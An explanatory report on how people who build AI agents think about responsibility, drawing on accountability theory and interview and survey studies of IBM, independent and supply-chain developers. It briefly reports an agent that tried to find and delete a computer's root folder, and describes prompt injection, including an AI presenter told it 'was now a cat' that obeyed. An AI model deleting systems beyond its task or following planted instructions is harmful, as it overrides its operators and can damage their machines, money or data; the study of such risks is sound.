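# How the people who build AI agents reason about responsibility for what the agents do

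## Who builds AI agents, and how their views are studied

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, using other programs as tools, with limited human supervision. Companies now give agents work that employees used to do, from answering customers to writing code. The practitioners who help build or ship agents include engineers, researchers, designers and product managers. They decide what an agent may do by itself and when it must stop and ask a person, so their ideas about harm and blame matter to people they will never meet. Most direct evidence on how they think dates from 2026, and other evidence comes from older studies of software and machine-learning staff.

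### A refund, step by step

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product and engineering teams, repeatedly uses refunds as an example. An agent that handles refunds for an online shop has three parts: a language model (the type of AI system behind chatbots), a set of tools, and written instructions. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the model follows instructions that the team adapted from the shop's refund policy. It calls one tool to find the order, checks the date and price that come back, calls another tool to pay the refund, and writes a reply. All this runs as a loop. The model picks a step and the tool returns a result to it, until the model answers without calling a tool or reaches a cap on the number of turns. OpenAI does not count a simple chatbot as an agent, because the model in a chatbot does not control a workflow.

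There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA's distinction between the range of actions open to an agent and its freedom to decide when and how to act is more useful than a definition. If a shop's agent can issue payments, rather than only read the order database, it can pay out money by mistake, and it then matters a good deal at which points people are involved. IMDA lists four arrangements, from a person who approves every step to a person who at most audits the actions afterwards. The shop might choose something in between, letting the agent pay refunds below $50 unaided and having an employee approve the rest.

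Somebody has to choose that figure. Practitioners also use their judgement when they rate the risk of an agent's tools. OpenAI advises teams to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake, and to use the ratings to trigger automatic pauses for checks.

### The people behind the agent

Six parties typically stand behind the refund:

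- The model developer trains the language model and sells access to it.
- The tool maker writes the programs that the model calls, such as the order search and the payment connection.
- The product team joins model, tools and instructions into a working agent and tests it.
- The client buys the agent. In this case that is the shop.
- The operator sets the agent running and gives it its task and permissions. Often this is the client's own support department, though it could be a contractor.
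- The user is the customer with the cracked kettle.

A large firm may train the model, write the tools and run the agent, while an open-source project may divide these jobs among strangers. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) traced the parties behind OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They found framework developers, model providers, plugin authors, platforms and individual operators, all connected by a licence that disclaims liability.

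The list omits people who are affected by the agent but have no part in it, such as the support workers whose calls it now takes. Harm to them, or to a customer the agent wrongly turns away, is called downstream harm because it arises after the builder has handed over a component or product.

### Responsibility and accountability

If the agent wrongly refuses refunds to several hundred customers, asking who is responsible means asking who should have prevented this or who should answer for it now. That is a moral question, and a person can be responsible even if no one ever questions them. Accountability is more practical and requires someone to explain their conduct to a person or body that can judge it and impose consequences.

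This framing goes back to the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper about the European Union, he described accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

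Scholars disagree about whether that last element is necessary, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens insists on it because an actor who risks nothing is merely supplying information. He prefers the term "consequences" to "sanctions", because an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still get a wrong put right, and because bad publicity can wreck a career without any formal penalty. Consequences need only be possible, so a forum that rarely punishes anyone can still hold people to account.

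Two common corporate practices do not meet this test. A company that publishes a safety report is being transparent, but no particular forum has to read the report or question anyone about it. Consulting outside groups before a launch is a way of taking advice, whereas accountability concerns past conduct (although knowing they may have to explain themselves later can make people careful beforehand).

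Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, the sense in which "accountable" is a compliment, from accountability as a mechanism. An engineer who lies awake over the refused refunds may well have the virtue, but the mechanism is missing if no manager, regulator or court can call on that engineer to explain. This difference matters when reading interviews, because builders can talk at length about how responsible they feel without saying whether anyone can hold them to account.

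*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the accountable party, who answers for a harm, from the liable party, who compensates the victim. The two need not be the same. Under strict liability, the law requires payment without proof of fault, so a shop could owe its customers money even if nobody there had done anything wrong.

### Many hands, and three other barriers

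The refused refunds could have several causes, so it is unclear who should answer for them. The model may have misread the policy, or the order tool may have returned the wrong date. The product team may have copied last year's policy into the instructions, or the operator may have switched off the human check during a busy week. Perhaps each contributed a small lapse that would have done no damage on its own.

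The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about governments, called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and later applied the idea to oil spills and bank failures in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). He rejected two simpler answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group. He proposed asking of each person whether their acts helped cause the outcome and whether they acted of their own will. This is fairer but takes much more work. For an automation agent, it would require records of who did what, which may be spread across half a dozen companies.

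In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in computing, the first of which was "many hands", the problem that many people contribute to a system. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, updated the list for machine learning. Software had always involved many contributors because of modularity, the practice of building a system from parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Machine learning adds another layer, because the ready-made model that a small firm downloads is already the work of many people elsewhere.

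Programmers have long treated bugs as regrettable but inevitable. The range of errors considered unavoidable shifts over time, since shipping an error starts to look negligent once a debugging tool can catch it. Machine learning makes more errors seem unavoidable, because a statistical model will get some cases wrong and its developers can say so in advance. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. The developers can attribute a missed tumour to the expected 6%, and if accuracy falls well below 94% in use, they can call that a bug.

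People can also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which played a causal part but had no intent. Blaming the computer is more tempting with an automation agent, because it does a job in which a human employee would once have taken the blame. Error rates can also make it easier to blame the machine. The detector's 6% can look like a property of the machine, although people decided to release it at that level. Cooper and colleagues point out that a firm can alternate between the two excuses, calling a mistake a bug and, when nobody accepts that, replying that the system is performing to specification.

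The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Firms claim strong property rights in their software but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what it does. They also cite trade secrets to deny access to independent auditors. Some blame the user, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving feature.

Cooper and colleagues think people can weaken these barriers, and their best evidence is algorithmic unfairness. Computer scientists came to expect developers to correct discriminatory outputs rather than dismiss them as bugs or as facts about the mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues find this too hopeful. They argue that in some arrangements no party exists that could answer for what happens, however hard anyone tries, because software cannot go to prison or feel remorse. But they also allow that changing the arrangement can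 make accountability possible, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. A shop could make such a change by putting a named employee in charge of its refund agent, with the power to stop it.

### How researchers learn what builders think

An interview lets the researcher ask follow-up questions, such as why a builder ranked a risk last or what the team did next. It records reasoning in the builder's own terms and can reveal things that scholars had missed. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 27 interviews and found that some practitioners had had no contact with the accountability standards meant for them, a condition that appeared in none of the 15 papers the team had reviewed. Researchers cannot use interviews like these to work out what proportion of builders hold a view. If eight of 35 interviewees bring up a worry, it does not follow that 23% of builders share it, or that the other 27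 interviewees lack it, since they may not have been asked.

Surveys can show how common a view is if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose a researcher writes to 1,000 engineers, 100 reply, and 60 of those say they have objected to a project. The survey result is 60%, but the true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 900 ever objected, to 96%, if all of them did. Ambiguous wording also causes problems, since "raising a concern" can mean either a remark over lunch or a threat to resign.

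An ethnographer spends weeks or months inside a workplace, sitting in on meetings and watching what people do. This is the best way to notice concerns that come up and then disappear from the agenda within days, without anyone deciding to drop them. But an ethnographer usually knows only one or two sites well, and the staff there know that someone is watching.

All three methods depend on who agrees to take part. People who volunteer to discuss ethics at work probably care more about it than colleagues who decline. Recruitment can add to this bias. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, found their experts through LinkedIn and personal contacts. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who had all already worked on the risks of their agents. A bias in a known direction can be useful. If even a group like this doesn't mention a harm, less attentive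 builders are unlikely to be working on it.

Participants also want to look good. Few people will tell a stranger that they foresaw a harm and shipped the product anyway. More will say they remember raising the concern, and some will sincerely believe it, because knowing the outcome changes what people remember. After a public failure, people tend to remember a vague unease as a clear warning, and after a success they tend to forget their doubts. The obvious check is to compare their accounts with emails, meeting notes and design documents from the time.

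Researchers usually need the employer's permission to see those, and an employer who grants access can also limit it. At IBM, an internal committee barred Lee and colleagues from recording participants' age or gender. The three people who coded the transcripts were IBM employees at the time, though authors from outside the company joined the analysis as a safeguard. Researchers can avoid needing permission by using former employees and leaked documents, but these sources have their own bias, since contented staff seldom leak.

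### Did the objection change anything?

A deployment decision is a decision to release, sell, restrict or withdraw a system, or to accept or drop a customer. Internal dissent means staff objecting to such a decision, either inside the firm or in public. Refusal goes further and means declining to do the work, by asking for reassignment, giving an ultimatum, resigning or turning down a job. Researchers can often document an objection, but its effect is much harder to establish because that depends on what the firm would have done if nobody had objected, which nobody can observe.

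Comparing the dissenters' written demand with the firm's eventual decision shows whether they asked for the change the firm made. For example, a firm might postpone a launch to repair the payment tool a month after engineers sign a letter, even though the letter demanded human review of every refund the agent refuses. Firms can also grant a related request, such as a new ethics committee, without changing the decision itself.

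When a firm gives way after staff dissent, other pressures may also have influenced it. The client may have had second thoughts, a regulator may have called, or the product may have been losing money. Timing helps to separate these explanations, because dissent is more likely to have mattered if the firm gave way before customers, the press or regulators had objected. Often one pressure leads to another, as when a staff letter reaches a newspaper and the coverage alarms the client. In that case, dissent was a cause, though it might have achieved nothing by itself.

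The reason a firm gives for a decision may understate or overstate the influence of its staff. Managers may deny that staff had any influence to avoid inviting another staff letter, or thank them warmly to make the firm look responsive. An internal record from before the announcement is better evidence than the announcement itself, as is an admission that embarrasses the person making it.

Any verdict on a recent case is provisional because the change may not last. A firm can drop a customer in spring and sign a similar contract the following year, after the people who objected have left. A launch may be postponed only briefly.

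Even a case that does well on all four questions shows only that dissent probably contributed. The known cases are also unrepresentative, because an engineer who objects to a feature in a private meeting leaves no public trace, whether the manager drops the feature or the engineer loses the argument and goes back to work.

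## Which risks agent developers notice and which they put first

The most detailed evidence on which risks agent developers notice comes from a study by Lee and colleagues of 35 developers at IBM. The developers came from different product teams, and their agents most often handled customer support, IT or corporate services. They thought hard about whether an agent would work and whether clients would accept it. They said much less about effects on people outside the product, such as workers whose jobs an agent takes over.

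### A questionnaire, a ranking and a bow-tie

Each developer first filled in a questionnaire. They described their product, then picked the three principles that concerned them most from a list of eight, which included privacy, reliability, fairness, accountability and wellbeing. Lee and colleagues had matched each principle with specific risks from the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue that two of them had helped write. Wellbeing, for example, covered the effects of agents on jobs, workers' dignity, people's ability to make their own choices, and the environment. The developers rated how relevant the risks under their three principles were to their product.

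The interviews took about an hour. For each principle a developer had picked, the interviewer asked about the last time the team had discussed a related risk. The researchers then drew five risks at random from those the developer had rated as relevant. The developer ranked them by importance for the product and explained the ranking, especially the top and bottom places.

In the last part, the developer took one risk that the team had already tried to reduce and drew a bow-tie diagram, a method from other safety-critical industries. The risk goes in the middle, with possible causes on the left and possible consequences on the right. Between each cause and the risk, the developer writes preventive controls, which stop the cause from producing the risk. Protective controls go on the right and limit or repair the damage afterward. For each control, the interviewer asked what the team had given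 up to have it.

### What the developers noticed

Lee and colleagues counted how many of the 35 developers raised each risk:

| Risk | Developers |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of personal data or company secrets | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, the systems an agent uses | 10 |
| An agent breaking the rules its developers gave it | 8 |
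| Different behaviour when the same task runs again | 8 |
| Unclear accountability for an agent's actions | 8 |
| Errors building up across models and tools | 7 |
| Delays building up across models and tools | 4 |
| Outsiders gaining control of an agent | 3 |

Inaccuracy is a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots because a mistake in one step carries into the next. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a five-step task succeeds 77% of the time and a ten-step task 60%. One developer of an IT agent set a minimum success rate of 80%, saying that anything worse would be "actively harming your system". To meet that standard over ten steps, each step must be right almost 98% of the time.

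Developers had practical reasons to care about tracing an agent's actions. One said that clients in regulated industries wanted a record of every step. Another pointed out that a team will struggle to fix an output it can't reproduce.

Some worries came from past incidents. A cybersecurity team had flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. The same developer found during testing that an attacker could hack the agent and take over the machine it ran on.

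The developers disagreed about who should be responsible for an agent's mistakes. One called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and would blame the worker if the agent performed badly. Another wanted to keep the agent's failures separate from the user's, so that no employer would fire someone for something the agent did.

Nine developers said agents were too new for their organisation to have settled practices or clear responsibilities, so they relied on their own judgement about which harms mattered. Eight described teams that were still arguing about what agents could realistically do. IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software at the time, but Lee and colleagues did not assess how well these covered agents.

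### What moved a risk up the list

When the developers explained their rankings, 14 mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would adopt the agent, and 12 failures once the product was live. Eleven mentioned legal or regulatory trouble, and nine mentioned clients' concerns or current business goals. Lee and colleagues infer an unwritten rule from these explanations: a risk gets attention when it threatens performance, adoption, compliance or a client's needs.

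The rule allows for concern about people, as long as they are users or clients. A developer whose agent answered questions about credit cards would not tolerate invented answers, because a mistake could cost users a lot of money. Another ranked the exposure of personal data to outside tools first because clients always asked about it. A third ranked the exploitation of users' trust last because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

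Developers also considered how ready they were to deal with a risk. They ranked risks higher when nobody yet knew how to fix them and lower when the fix was straightforward. This makes sense for a team deciding where to spend its thinking time, but it can leave simple fixes undone for a long time. Developers also ranked risks lower when they trusted the technology. One put faulty tool calls last because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore", especially with larger models.

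Developers could rank a risk high and still do little about it. The most common obstacle, mentioned by 22 developers, was the engineering effort. Controls make a complicated system more complicated, and someone has to maintain them as new kinds of attack appear. Twelve developers said controls made the agent perform worse, ten said the work competed with business priorities, and nine said they were short of time.

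Fifteen developers regarded some risks as another team's responsibility or outside their role. One, who said "I'm the tech guy," would make the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible and leave the rest to the organisation. Others wanted to act but couldn't. For example, one agent depended on a tool with a security flaw, but the team in charge of the tool did not consider the flaw a priority, so the agent's developers had to look for a workaround.

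These findings all come from one company, IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses. That may be why clients come up so often. The participants' experience with risk and the transcript coders' jobs at IBM could also have influenced the findings, although the conclusion that business success decides which risks get attention is not flattering to IBM.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, found a similar pattern. It collected answers from practitioners behind 86 agents that were in use or on trial. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top development priority for 38% of practitioners, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The researchers, two of whom work at IBM Research, recruited partly through their own professional networks, but the agents covered 26 fields, from finance to healthcare.

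The IBM developers may have given commercial answers because the interviewer had asked what mattered for a commercial product. Roberts and Zarrin (2026) asked a more directly moral question in *From Values to Frameworks*. They gave 11 people who develop, market or sell agents a set of ethical dilemmas, including one about an agent that schedules workers' shifts and is accused of discrimination. Most interviewees still very rarely reasoned from values such as fairness or dignity. Many argued from the law, company policy or business practice. A few reasoned morally, including a product manager who said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong." Eleven interviews are a small sample, but they suggest that the question doesn't fully explain the IBM result.

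People whose job is to govern agents have different priorities. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. About 80% rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. In ten further interviews, governance staff worried about problems that a single product team might never see. For example, someone with access to patient records can build an agent and share it with a colleague who lacks that access, and the colleague can then get the records through the agent. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software and benefits if executives want more controls.

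### Jobs and privacy

Job displacement appeared on only one of the 35 ranking boards in the IBM study. The developer who included it worked on a customer-support agent and ranked it fourth out of five.

The other 34 developers never had the chance to rank jobs, so this doesn't show that they thought jobs unimportant. Developers could rank a risk only if they had picked the matching principle and rated the risk as relevant, and it then came up in the random draw. The earlier choice of principles is more telling, because 32 of the 35 developers left wellbeing, the principle that covered jobs, out of their top three.

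Developers also tended to leave out other social harms or rank them low. Only two developers had discrimination on their boards, and both put it last. Environmental harm came last or second to last on all three boards where it appeared. The one clear exception was a developer of a healthcare agent, who ranked the loss of human agency first.

Lee and colleagues list privacy, along with job displacement, among the harms that developers put off until later. Yet their appendix shows that 16 developers had a leak of personal or confidential information on their boards, and 13 of those put such a leak first. The two findings are consistent if "privacy" covers both leaks and how much an agent needs to know about its users. The Risk Atlas puts personal data in the same category as company secrets and describes an agent revealing them to the wrong person or tool. Clients fear that kind of leak and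 ask about it. Developers said much less about how much an agent needs to know, though an agent that acts for someone may need their messages, records and past requests. It is fair to say that this broader kind of privacy ranked low.

Lee and colleagues argue that organisations have few channels for raising harms to society. They do not think the developers were ignorant of these harms. Bug reports, client meetings, security tests and legal reviews each bring certain risks to a team's attention, but a support worker whose hours have been cut at a client's call centre has no comparable way to reach the people who built the agent.

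The explanation is plausible, but the interviews could not rule out others. Developers may have been reluctant to discuss job losses with an interviewer who worked for their employer, or they may have had reasons to think automation was justified. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 72% of practitioners gave reducing human work hours as a reason for building their agents.

Members of the public do raise these subjects. Jobs and privacy were among the main concerns about AI in a 2023 survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries by Kelley and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues cite. The comparison is loose, since the public was thinking about AI in general and the developers about one product. Lee and colleagues suggest software that prompts teams to consider harms they might have missed, and exercises that help developers picture the people affected. They add that these methods work only if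 managers give work on risks the same weight as commercial goals.

### One risk through the bow-tie

The online shop's refund agent shows how the bow-tie diagram works. The shop is invented, but the controls are the kinds IBM developers described. The team writes in the middle of the diagram that the agent calls the payment tool with the wrong details and refunds the wrong amount.

The causes go on the left. The customer may have written something vague, such as "same problem as last time". One preventive control is to have a model rewrite the message as explicit steps before the agent acts, which adds time and computing cost. The payment tool may accept any amount the model gives it. The team can restrict the tool to refunding the price on the order record, but then the agent cannot offer half the money back for a small dent. Or the order search may be slow, and the model may carry on without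 the result. To prevent this, the team can set a time limit after which the agent treats the search as failed, though some customers will have to ask again.

The consequences go on the right, and the interviewer asked who would suffer from each one. The shop loses money if the refund is too large, and the customer does if it is too small. One protective control is to make payments reversible, perhaps by holding them for a day, but that makes every honest customer wait a day longer. Two IBM developers warned that some actions cannot be undone. Another consequence is that the shop's staff may be unable to tell an angry customer what went wrong. A log of every tool call helps, provided someone has time to read it.

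A bow-tie diagram starts with something going wrong. A team could write harm to outsiders on its right-hand side, but the diagram leaves out harm caused by an agent that works correctly. For example, a support worker can lose her job to a refund agent that pays every customer the right amount.

### Why controls make agents less useful

Nearly all the controls in the refund example take something away from the agent or its customers. Lee and colleagues see a conflict between capability and risk control. People buy agents because they can pursue broad goals, use many tools, adapt to surprises and work without supervision, but these abilities also create the risks. One developer said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Fifteen developers made their agents less adaptable by fixing some actions or answers in advance. Eight limited the tools, seven had a person confirm or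 revise the agent's actions, and five gave the agent easier goals.

One team replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own search queries. The agent handled more kinds of request but gave less repeatable results. By the time of the interview, the team had turned it into a predefined workflow, which was closer to the original design.

Human approval is the most obvious control, but it can take a lot of staff time. If the shop's agent handles 400 refunds a day and a person spends two minutes checking each one, the checks take more than 13 hours of work a day, which may leave the shop with little reason to use an agent.

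Approval also helps only if people look closely at what they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, and 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Those who knew of one did not report more careful approval than those who didn't. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports and don't explain the pattern, but they give reason to doubt that human approval is a reliable safeguard.

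Teams can have software do the checking instead. Fourteen IBM developers checked their agents' work, often by having a second model review the output, but 17 worried that such controls were themselves inconsistent. Suppose the refund agent makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 refunds, and a checking model catches 80% of the mistakes but wrongly flags 4% of the correct refunds. Ten mistakes still get through, and a person has to review 78 flagged refunds, 38 of which were correct.

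Developers also find it hard to tell whether a control works. Ten IBM developers struggled to assess risks at all, sometimes because nobody could say what a correct answer would be. Builders of coding agents have similar trouble. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders at 12 organisations and surveyed 80 more. They found that teams could end up treating a test as the standard for good behaviour because the test existed. They also found that an agent's behaviour could change when the provider updated the model, even if the team had changed nothing, so a control that passed its tests may later fail them.

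The conflict between controlling an agent and keeping it capable is a matter of degree. Some controls leave the agent's abilities alone, such as source references that let users check an answer, backup systems and ordinary code review. A tightly limited agent can also still be worth having. In 16 of the 20 case studies by Pan and colleagues, the agent followed a structured workflow, and in their survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Yet of the practitioners who had compared their agent with other software or with human staff, 83% preferred the agent. That figure probably overstates the preference for agents, because the researchers looked only at systems that had reached a trial or full use. The data end in November 2025, and teams may allow more steps now.

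### Independent developers in China

IBM developers have clients, lawyers and security staff who point out risks to them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, interviewed 28 people in China who built agents without such support. They worked alone or in small groups on their own projects, and many shared what they built through chat groups or social media. They included students, engineers, teachers and a news worker, and only one had a background in security or privacy. The interviews covered security and privacy, so they don't show whether these developers considered effects on jobs.

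These developers thought about risk from the user's side, and 16 of them saw themselves as their users' peers, working out of enthusiasm or curiosity. One decided against using camera data because many users would refuse to adopt the system. The developers also worried about wrong answers and harmful content. For instance, a child might ask an educational agent how to make a bomb. Zhang and colleagues say the developers mistook the limitations of language models for security and privacy risks. That seems a little harsh, since bomb-making advice for children is a serious harm whatever its category, and the risks the developers missed are a bigger problem than the ones they miscategorized.

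Only one of the 28 developers brought up prompt injection without being asked. In this attack, someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. Another developer had seen a harmless version. A viewer sent a message telling an AI presenter that it was now a cat and should meow 100 times, and it started meowing. An attacker could use the same trick on an agent with access to email or payments. Eleven developers did not know about certain other attacks even when the interviewer named them.

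Developers' privacy practices also fell short of their intentions. Many promised to protect their users' data and seem to have meant it. But 13 admitted to sending the data to outside services or storing it without encryption, and 21 rarely read the privacy policies and other documentation of the services they used. One told users that the administrators could read their chats and promised to avoid doing so whenever possible. The developer said users generally accepted this.

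Both the IBM developers and the independent developers pay attention to a risk when the people whose approval the product needs would notice it. For IBM developers those people are mostly clients and regulators, and for the independent developers they are users in a chat group. Ten of the independent developers also used fixed workflows to keep their agents reliable, so the conflict between capability and control isn't limited to large companies.

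The IBM and independent developers differ most clearly on security, since ten IBM developers raised attacks on the systems their agents use. This may partly reflect how the researchers ran the two studies, because the IBM participants had worked on agent risks before and their questionnaire listed several kinds of attack. Institutions probably matter too. IBM's cybersecurity team caught the agent trying to delete the root folder, while eleven of the independent developers said their products received little or no legal or regulatory scrutiny.

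IBM developers also passed some responsibility to other teams, and ten of the independent developers passed some to users or to the platforms and model providers they relied on. Nine put off security and privacy work until their product had grown or a threat had appeared. One developer said that any problem on a platform or cloud service was the provider's responsibility, and complained that platforms make people agree to the opposite when they register.

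## How responsibility is passed along the chain of suppliers

Disagreements like this one between a developer and a platform can arise wherever one supplier passes a part to another. Most AI systems contain parts from several organisations, and the people who make one part can sincerely believe that someone else is responsible for ethical questions about the finished system.

### How modularity moves a question along

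Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, trace much of this belief to modularity. Each module has an interface, which specifies its inputs and outputs, and an implementation, the code that produces those outputs. Programmers who use a module need to understand only the interface.

This arrangement also moves responsibility, as the shop's refund agent shows. Suppose its payment tool takes an order number and an amount and returns a confirmation.

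1. The tool maker wants to sell to as many shops as possible, so the tool accepts any amount.
2. The tool maker doesn't know which shops will use it, whether a person or an agent will call it, or whether anyone will check the payments.
3. Without those facts, the tool maker can't say who might get hurt, only that any payment tool can pay the wrong amount.
4. The tool maker concludes that the problem belongs to whoever builds the tool into a product, since they will know what it is for.
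5. The product team knows what the tool is for but not how it works inside. The team assumes that a widely sold tool checks refunds against orders, and it leaves the refund policy to the shop.
6. The shop assumes that the product team has tested all this.

Each party has a point, but nobody has checked whether the agent can refund more than the customer paid.

In this example, people disclaim responsibility because they lack knowledge. Widder (2023) makes the same connection in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*. To think properly about ethics, people would need to know about the parts they use and how their own work will eventually be used. The supply chain splits up that knowledge, so they feel less responsible for thinking about ethics.

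Lack of knowledge is seldom the only barrier to responsible work on AI. Ruster's review of earlier research, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists modularity and the supply-chain metaphor as one of four common barriers. The others are the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, and the culture of the organisation.

### Twenty-seven engineers, upstream and downstream

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people with AI expertise in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The interviewees came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, and all but one were men. They readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they almost always thought that someone outside their own team should deal with it.

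The engineers described their work as upstream or downstream, meaning further from or closer to the end user. They believed that builders gain control over a system's effects as they adapt it to a particular use. A researcher near the top of the chain had worked on a general procedure for optimising machine-learning models, with potentially endless applications. He could think of nothing worrying about it beyond the general ways people can abuse machine learning. One comparison from high in the chain was to a maker of pipe-making equipment, who can say "I didn't make the gun" if a customer turns the pipe into gun barrels.

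An engineer in the middle of the chain assembled existing components into demonstrations of machine translation. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying open-source framework, because he hadn't built it. He thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility for any bias in the translations. He also expected the next engineer to know about bias already.

By this logic, someone near the bottom of the chain should take up the question of responsibility. The technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality services for defence clients did so in part, since he wanted the company to vet its customers. But programme managers stood between him and the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects", and the company was changing its process to keep him out of customer conversations. He was also uneasy that his product depended on headsets from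 Facebook, a supplier he didn't trust.

Some other obstacles had little to do with software design. One participant had no time set aside for responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. A user-experience researcher thought someone who talked to customers might be well placed to fill in an ethics assessment, but engineers usually filled it in, and doing so wasn't his role. Another participant learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but wished staff had been given a chance to take part in it.

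One participant knew all his current clients and believed that none of them did harm, but he expected to lose track once the product went public and had perhaps 10,000 clients. Others used growth as a reason to avoid ethical discussions, which they feared would slow sales and drive customers away.

Bias and privacy were partial exceptions. Scandals and data-protection law had made both familiar, and a team could turn a narrow version of either into a self-contained task. As a result, a researcher who worked on military AI worried about measurable bias in weapons but was less concerned about bias in the military's choice of targets.

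These interviews predate most of today's agents. A team building an automation agent is usually fairly far down the supply chain, because it chooses the model, the tools and the task. If the engineers are right that developers have more control when software has a narrower use, agent builders should accept more responsibility than people who write general-purpose code. Yet 15 of the 35 IBM developers regarded some risks as another team's job or outside their role.

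### Where other practitioners place responsibility

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities. The practitioners attributed responsibility to the lawmakers, employers and clients who set limits before the work began, and to the users and machines that shaped the results afterwards.

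One public-sector practitioner gave priority to whether a project was legal and described ethics as "nice to think about". A practitioner at a company relied on its ethical motto, an acronym, but couldn't remember what the letters stood for. Another, who advised clients, would refuse to do anything illegal for them but said that "ultimately, it's up to the client". Others placed responsibility on users, and one compared providing technology to making guns for an army. Some also attributed responsibility to the machines, because a system that learns can develop in ways its makers didn't foresee, and that argument is more tempting when agents act without instruction.

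The practitioners kept some responsibility for themselves. Clients and managers told them what to build but usually not how, and many decisions about how to build a system affect its users. One practitioner admitted that they and their colleagues often made trade-offs naively, based on their own experience, without understanding what those trade-offs meant for others.

Orr and Davis describe clients and executives as having more power than practitioners but less technical knowledge. When something goes wrong, the client can therefore excuse itself by saying that it never understood the model, and the practitioner by saying that the client made the decision.

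Developers have long passed responsibility to users. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a study of industry practice, found that developers placed the main responsibility on users, regardless of how much responsibility they themselves showed. They thought of harm as mostly physical and ignored social and emotional effects. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a technology developer still assigned responsibility for ethics to the "applicator" of a technology, arguing that its creator can never know how people will apply it.

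The 63 staff interviewed at a large multinational technology company in 2020 and 2021 were more divided. Some thought that everyone involved shared responsibility, and some wanted to split it by component. Others named the engineers, the product owner, the people who deployed the system or the chief executive, and several didn't know. Staff turnover added to the confusion, because a system could keep running after its builder had left and nobody had taken it over. Some engineers wanted to do more than hand their models over. They wanted a reliable way to warn colleagues who might use the models later.

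*Who Should Act?* (Popova and colleagues, 2024) identifies three stances that technology practitioners take when they talk about ethical responsibility, according to *Power, Ethics, and Resistance in Tech Work*, an account of a journal club's discussion of the paper. Practitioners who speak as "I" take responsibility personally and often find it a strain. Those who speak as "we" spread it across a team or organisation, which can dilute it. Those who speak of "they" shift it to outsiders, such as ethicists or users. People move between these stances, so an interview may record only the one someone takes that day.

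Builders may also have more power than they suggest. In 2022, an interviewer asked 40 AI developers from various industries and countries about the ethics of their work. Many called their technology a neutral tool and said the ethical responsibility lay with its users. But 17 said they could pause a project, or pull a component from a live system, to investigate possible harm. Another 13 could take the matter to a manager, seven had no such authority, and the other three weren't asked. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, but they are a good reason to ask builders who say they have no control what they are allowed to do.

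*Excuses, excuses* (2025) also reinterprets existing studies, using the ideas of the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, and finds that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role. But they lack a strong community that could scrutinise their choices, and their workplaces often make it hard to act well. People in Orr and Davis's interviews likewise worried about effects that they described as beyond their control. *AI's moral architects*, Maastricht University's profile of the researcher Tricia Griffin, reports her view that developers are professionals who make moral decisions with their code.

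### What 272 experts said

Practitioners often place responsibility with parties further down the supply chain, but a large panel of experts placed it further up. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries in three rounds from September to November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers.

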